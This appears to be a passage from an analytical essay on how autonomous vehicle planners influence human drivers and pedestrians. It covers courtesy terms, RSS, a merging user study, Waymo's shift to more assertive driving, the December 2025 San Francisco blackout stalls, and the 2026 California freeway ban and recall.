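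The mathematics of limits can even serve to demand influence. Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, use control barrier functions, which usually keep a robot away from danger, to push a driver towards a chosen behaviour. To slow someone down, they require the quantity

ψ = v_max − v_H

to become at least zero, where v_H is the human's speed and v_max is the speed the designers want them to stay under. The robot car's actions then gradually bring the driver's speed down. Chari and colleagues distinguish this from being "socially aware", which means taking account of one's effects on people without necessarily trying to change what they do. A safety cap applies equally to both kinds of car.

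### How the other driver experiences it

Engineers usually judge these planners by collisions, speed and successful manoeuvres. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) propose a framework that also covers the driver of the other car. It has four parts: how the encounter makes that driver feel, how they interpret the automated car's behaviour, how much effort the encounter takes, and how well the automated car carries out its task.

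The case study used the planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016, with its weights retuned for a new simulator. Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each drove 40 merges, half with the other participant and half with the automated car, sometimes on the motorway and sometimes on the slip road. Participants believed that their partner was always driving the other car.

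The automated car did almost as well as a person, judged by the order in which the cars merged. That order changed only slightly, although the difference was statistically significant when the participant was merging. There were 11 collisions with the automated car and 3 between humans, but this difference was not significant.

The drivers' own experience was worse. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which Scarì and colleagues take as a sign of greater mental workload. They were also less likely to report, using buttons on the steering wheel, that they felt safe at the end of a merge with it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and some described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. Seven of the 13 said they became more cautious in response, including one who "let them go ahead". Five said they took the initiative,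 for instance by speeding up to get ahead.

The study tested only one planner, without a courtesy term, so it can't establish whether courtesy would have made people more comfortable. Some of the unease may have come from jerky acceleration rather than any attempt at influence. The simulator had no mirrors, and asking about colours may have encouraged people to remember differences. Even so, the cautious drivers show a weakness in the usual measures, because a car can merge successfully more often if it unsettles people so much that they let it through.

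### Who can be pushed

The table compares how the three limits work when a robot needs someone to make room.

| Limit | Does the robot still move? | Who bears the delay? | Could it exploit a cautious driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy term | Yes, unless λ is too high for its planning horizon | The other driver at low λ, the robot at high λ | Yes, if it assumes that people who yield easily don't mind |
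| Selfishness factor | Yes, unless α is close to 0 | Either, depending on α and on who slows first | Yes, by going ahead of someone who slows down |
| RSS | Only if there is a large enough gap or someone opens one | The robot until then, and afterwards anyone who made room | Yes, because cautious drivers leave larger gaps |

None of them fully protects a cautious driver. If a planner with a courtesy term infers how much people mind delay from their behaviour, a driver who always gives way will seem hardly to mind it. Suppose the planner gives a second of this driver's delay half the usual weight. In the merge with room behind, the λ at which the car drops back then rises from about 1.4 to 2.75, so a car with λ = 2 would go behind an average driver but cut in ahead of the cautious one. Designers could prevent this by giving a second of delay the same weight for everyone.

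Bansal and colleagues describe the same pattern, though they present it as the planner adapting well. The robot car accelerated and merged ahead when the human braked at the start, but let the human go first when the human accelerated. Over many encounters, a driver who habitually brakes would usually end up behind the robot car.

RSS lets a car merge ahead of a driver who leaves 64 m in front of them at 15 m/s, but not ahead of one who leaves 17 m. The car would therefore repeatedly merge in front of careful drivers but not tailgaters. Each merge would be safe, but careful drivers would bear most of the delay because they obey the rules.

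### Is a smaller nudge still a nudge?

One could object that these limits change only the amount of influence. In the earlier drift example, a courtesy penalty of ½λ for each m/s² of the driver's braking reduces the best drift from 1 to 1 − ½λ. At λ = 1, the car drifts half as far towards the line and the driver brakes half as hard, but the planner still chooses the drift because it makes the driver ease off. Adjusting λ won't satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to use other people's responses as a means to an end.

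The reply is that human drivers influence each other all the time. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) draws on an experiment in which nine pairs of drivers approached a point where two roads became one. Neither driver had right of way, they couldn't talk, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. They avoided a collision in 962 of 990 trials by speeding up and slowing down. The movements that signalled each driver's plan also influenced what the other driver did. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that automated vehicles must influence people in cooperative ways as well as respond to them.

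This is a good defence of an ordinary merge, but it depends on the influence going both ways. Siebinga and colleagues note that interaction-aware controllers typically assume that the human only responds. A car that plans this way may treat its own courtesy as the only concession that matters and miss a driver's signals of refusal. The defence is also weaker for manoeuvres whose purpose the driver can't recognise, such as slowing down to make someone impatient, because the driver can't refuse a request they don't know about. In an ordinary merge, the driver can refuse by closing the gap, and under RSS the car then has to stay in its own lane.

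## What robotaxis show about caution and assertiveness

Robotaxi companies have to decide how long a car should wait for other people and how firmly it should claim its turn. Alphabet's Waymo cars used to let almost everyone go first, but since 2025 the company has deliberately made them more assertive. San Francisco officials still complain about Waymos that stop and block the road. California regulators have banned Waymos from freeways because the cars kept driving when they should have stopped.

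### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, gave one reason in 2025, "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable." According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), Waymo also wanted to get passengers to their destinations a bit faster, and its own data, which SFist had not seen, indicated that the changes made the cars safer. Margines's point about predictability is plausible. If a car has the right to go and doesn't, the driver waiting for it has to work out what it will do next.

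Six months later, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco and said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Mobileye's engineers gave a similar reason for rejecting the rule that a careful car should never affect other road users.

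Some of the changes don't require anyone to make room. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck has stopped in the lane. Traffic rules forbid crossing the double yellow line to pass it, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymos now do too. On an empty street, this only means giving one rule more weight than the other.

The cars also leave smaller margins. At crosswalks, they start rolling once a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. The car saved a little time without him having to walk any faster, so its planner could have produced this behaviour with a fixed forecast of his movement.

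Four-way stops are more like the merge. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley recalled that if a Waymo and another car arrived together, the Waymo would always let the other go. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn. It can do so only if the other drivers wait, and some may wait only because they see it start to move.

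Bindley also saw a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. That car was presumably already holding back the cross traffic, so the Waymo could use the same opening, much as HiCrowd's robot follows a group of people through a crowd.

None of this shows what Waymo changed in its software. Waymo researchers worked on the 2021 paper by Tolstaya and colleagues about conditional forecasts, but the cars may not use that method. Engineers could also make a car bolder by lowering the penalty for coming close to others or, as Distelzweig and colleagues did, by giving the planner more manoeuvres to choose from.

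### The San Francisco blackout

The most detailed public record of robotaxi stalls covers 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymos stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. At a conference with state regulators three weeks later, Waymo would not say how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo gave the figures at the end of January.

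In that filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of these events ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest.

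Waymo's explanation is mainly about slow answers from remote workers and has little to do with how its cars forecast other drivers. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests started arriving much faster than usual and the answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

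A small shortfall in staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 12 minutes. Some of those cars will be standing in junctions, where they slow nearby traffic and make other junctions harder to cross.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counted 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight during the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate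 the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut itself.

Firefighters had to move at least one car out of their way. At a later hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to clear its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The problem also occurs outside blackouts. Futurism reports that calls from the city's traffic managers to Waymo about such problems average about 20 minutes.

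Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun telling the cars when an area has lost power, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Here, that mainly means asking for permission less often. A car that needs an answer from a remote worker will wait for it, however well the car predicts other drivers.

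### Which stalls look like freezing

Robotaxi stalls that look the same to a bystander can have different causes. The table sorts the common kinds by whether a planner that ignored its influence on people could have caused them.

| Where the car stops | Likely reasons | Could ignoring its influence be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| At a dark traffic light | It is waiting for a remote worker to confirm that it can go | Not while it waits for the answer |
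| Behind a double-parked truck | A rule against crossing the centre line, or a failure to recognise that the truck is parked | Only if oncoming drivers would have to make room |
| At a green light | The junction ahead is full, or the car has detected something it can't identify | Rarely |
| Where police direct traffic by hand | It can't interpret gestures that override the signals | Rarely |
| Among other robotaxis | Each car is waiting for another to move | Partly |
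| At a tied four-way stop | A policy of letting others go first, or a forecast that they will go regardless | Possibly |
| At a congested merge | There is no long enough gap unless somebody slows down | Yes |

Waymo notes in its filing that not all of the 1,593 stoppages were at dark traffic lights. Some may have had routine causes, such as "a congested merge" or yielding behind another stationary vehicle. The congested merge is the best candidate for an example of the freezing robot problem, but Waymo doesn't give a number for either cause.

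Even a confirmed stop at a merge wouldn't show that the planner ignored the car's influence on other drivers, because a car with an accurate conditional forecast would also wait if the drivers beside it were unwilling to let it in. To tell which happened, engineers would have to run the prediction model on the recorded scene to forecast what the driver behind would have done if the car had started to move over. If the model gives a high chance of a gap and the planner never used that forecast, the car froze in Trautman's sense. Waymo could run this test on its own records, but an outsider watching a video can't.

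The old behaviour at four-way stops is also a plausible case, because the other drivers would often have waited if the Waymo had moved off. But engineers could have produced the same behaviour with a simple rule that the car yields in every tie, which would make it wait even when its forecast was correct.

Robotaxis can also block each other. A quarter of the 42 reports from the blackout mentioned more than one driverless car. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote workers treat each car independently. When two cautious human drivers meet in a narrow street, one usually loses patience and goes first. If two cars run the same software and each waits for the other, neither has a reason to move first.

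Before the changes, one of the people Bindley interviewed spent several minutes in a Waymo stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. The rule about the centre line may explain the whole delay, but causes can also combine. On a busy street, even a car that will cross the line needs a gap in the oncoming traffic, and oncoming drivers may have to slow down to provide one.

### What the official counts leave out

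Until recently, California's regulators had no systematic record of these events. In its 2024 decision introducing stoppage reporting, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) noted that its programmes did not require detailed information about incidents without a collision, such as cars that "are not moving when they should be".

The new definition still misses most freezing. Suppose that a car needs an 8-second gap in oncoming traffic to get round a parked truck. Oncoming vehicles pass at random, at a rate of λ per second, and none of them slows down for it. The average wait for a gap of T seconds is

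(e^{λT} − λT − 1) / λ

If a vehicle passes every 4 seconds on average, the car waits about 18 seconds, but if one passes every 2 seconds, it waits about 99. A car that waited 99 seconds when somebody would have let it through after five would annoy the drivers behind it, but the wait would not count because it is below the 120-second threshold. Longer waits don't count either if the car eventually finds a gap without help. Needless detours never count, so a car that missed its exit because nobody had left a gap would not appear in the data.

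The count also includes stops unrelated to planning. Waymo objects that without an expert review of each event, no one can be sure the car needed the assistance it received.

The public can see very little of what companies report. According to Platform Aeronaut, an index of the filings, Waymo's public file of individual stoppages has only one row for each quarter from spring 2025 to spring 2026. San Francisco can't see the durations and locations in the confidential version, and SFMTA has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, publishes more. Its file for April to June 2026 lists 935 stoppages without a driver on board, alongside about 50,000 driverless trip records. If each row is a separate event or trip, that is nearly two stoppages per hundred trips. The total doesn't show how many stoppages involved another driver who would have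 made room.

Crash data are better, but they measure something different. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* describes a reinsurer's comparison with human drivers, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for damage to property and 92% fewer for injuries to people. The differences are large, even allowing for the company's concentration in cities and its short history.

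The insurance comparison would probably miss much of the harm that hesitation causes, because when a car stops unexpectedly and is hit from behind, the claim is usually made against the driver behind. None of these figures counts rear-end collisions separately, so we can't tell from them whether assertive driving has reduced such collisions.

They also don't show that assertive driving has been harmless. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts Waymo's collisions in California at 7.1 per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up 0.9 from the quarter before, while complaints fell by 2, to 13.0. More assertive driving could have reduced complaints and increased collisions, but the collision rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, Waymo received 40% more trip requests that quarter, and the change in driving style had started months earlier.

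Companies don't always report the same kinds of crash to every authority. The Frisc found that Waymo had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about hitting a raccoon, but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that damaged a Waymo car and killed someone in another vehicle. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but these don't include cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it.

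### Cars that keep going

Since the change, people have also complained that some Waymos drive too assertively. Bindley describes one that made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers and others that changed lanes without signalling. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services.

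Federal agencies are investigating more serious incidents, including a Waymo that struck a child near a California school and reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses in Austin, according to an article on the investing platform Webull. Passing a stopped school bus breaks a rule that protects children, but it is weak evidence about influence-aware planning because the car hasn't misjudged how far another driver would give way.

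The same distinction matters for the events of November 2026. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, using patrol cars to slow or stop everyone behind them so that a crew could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that approached the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, and hesitated. An officer steered into the opening, and the Waymo went back into line.

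In ordinary traffic, an assertive car should edge towards a gap to see whether others will let it in. Here the gap was open because the police were keeping it clear, and the car apparently did not treat their manoeuvre as an instruction to stay back. A better model of how the patrol cars would respond might have led it to give up sooner, but it mainly needed to recognise that it should not try to enter the gap at all.

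In the other incident behind the ban, which involved no negotiation, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into such zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the site and there were no collisions.

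The DMV's ban took effect on 11 November. It applied only to freeways in California, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety. The state's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

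On 20 November, Waymo also issued a recall, which it is carrying out through a software update. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall covers weaknesses in how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic. Hogan sees both as signs that driving is social as well as a matter of rules. That is true of a police officer's wave, but the wave is a command, whereas drivers can refuse to give way to a car that edges forward.

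The ban is therefore poor evidence that Waymo has made its cars merge too aggressively. Regulators did not examine how the cars treat other drivers when changing lanes, so the ban doesn't show that they merge acceptably either. With the cars off the freeways, there will also be less evidence about merging at speed.

### When people know the car will stop

An operator that responds to such incidents by making its cars more cautious may create another problem, because people learn how the cars behave. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a version of the game of chicken. When a pedestrian and a car meet at a crosswalk, the best outcome for each is to go first, the next best is to wait, and the worst is to collide.

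| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 10, car 0 | Pedestrian −10,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 0, car 10 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If q is the chance that the car fails to stop, the pedestrian gains by crossing when

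10(1 − q) − 10,000q > 0

which is true if q is below about one in a thousand. Human drivers may be distracted, drunk or simply unwilling to stop. If one in a hundred of them keeps going, crossing in front of them is worth about −90, so a sensible pedestrian waits to see the car slow down. If only one robotaxi in 100,000 would fail to stop, crossing is worth 9.9.

Safer cars give pedestrians less reason to yield. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross in front of self-driving cars with impunity. This could make city streets better for walking, but it could also slow the cars down so much that fewer people want to use them.

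The delay grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose each pedestrian occupies the car's path for 6 seconds, people arrive at random, and none of them ever holds back. By the same formula used for gaps in traffic, the car waits about 6 seconds if one pedestrian arrives every 5 seconds on average. With one every 2 seconds, it waits 32 seconds, and with one every second, as might happen outside a stadium, it waits more than six and a half minutes. Human drivers get through such crowds because eventually a pedestrian isn't sure the next car will stop and holds back.

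Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people act more boldly around automated cars. In a field test for *Behavioral Adaptations of Human Drivers Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2022), Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated than in front of a human-driven one. They also came closer after hearing favourable information about how such cars behave. In *Interaction between Pedestrians and Automated Vehicles* (2018), Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues used a car that only appeared to drive itself and found no significant difference in the gaps pedestrians would accept.

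These results are compatible if people respond to how they expect a particular car to behave rather than to the fact that it is automated. A pedestrian who has never encountered a self-driving car has no reason to trust it to brake, whereas San Franciscans had years to learn that a Waymo would let them go first. Expectations can also make people more cautious, as they did for some drivers in Scarì and colleagues' study.

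Modelling a car's influence on people doesn't solve this problem. If people have learned that the car always stops, an accurate conditional forecast will predict that they keep walking, or close the gap, whatever the car does. In the merge example, the chance that the driver behind yields might fall from 80% to 20%. An influence-aware planner would then be right to stay in its lane, and its behaviour would look the same as that of a planner with a fixed forecast.

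To change this, the car has to act in a way that changes what people expect. One firm move at a four-way stop saves the car only a few seconds. Most of the benefit goes to other cars in the fleet, which meet the same drivers over the following months, and to the company that runs them. So even if no individual planner had an incentive to make people more willing to yield, the company could still have that incentive, and giving each car's planner a path-specific objective would not remove it.

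Whether this is manipulation depends partly on how open the company is about it, and Waymo has told newspapers what it is doing. It also depends on what people lose. At a four-way stop, the car that arrives first is entitled to go first, so other drivers who learn to expect a robotaxi to take its turn lose only an advantage they had no right to. But pedestrians usually have priority at a crosswalk. If robotaxis became pushy enough to make them hang back, the cars would save time by discouraging people from using a legal right.
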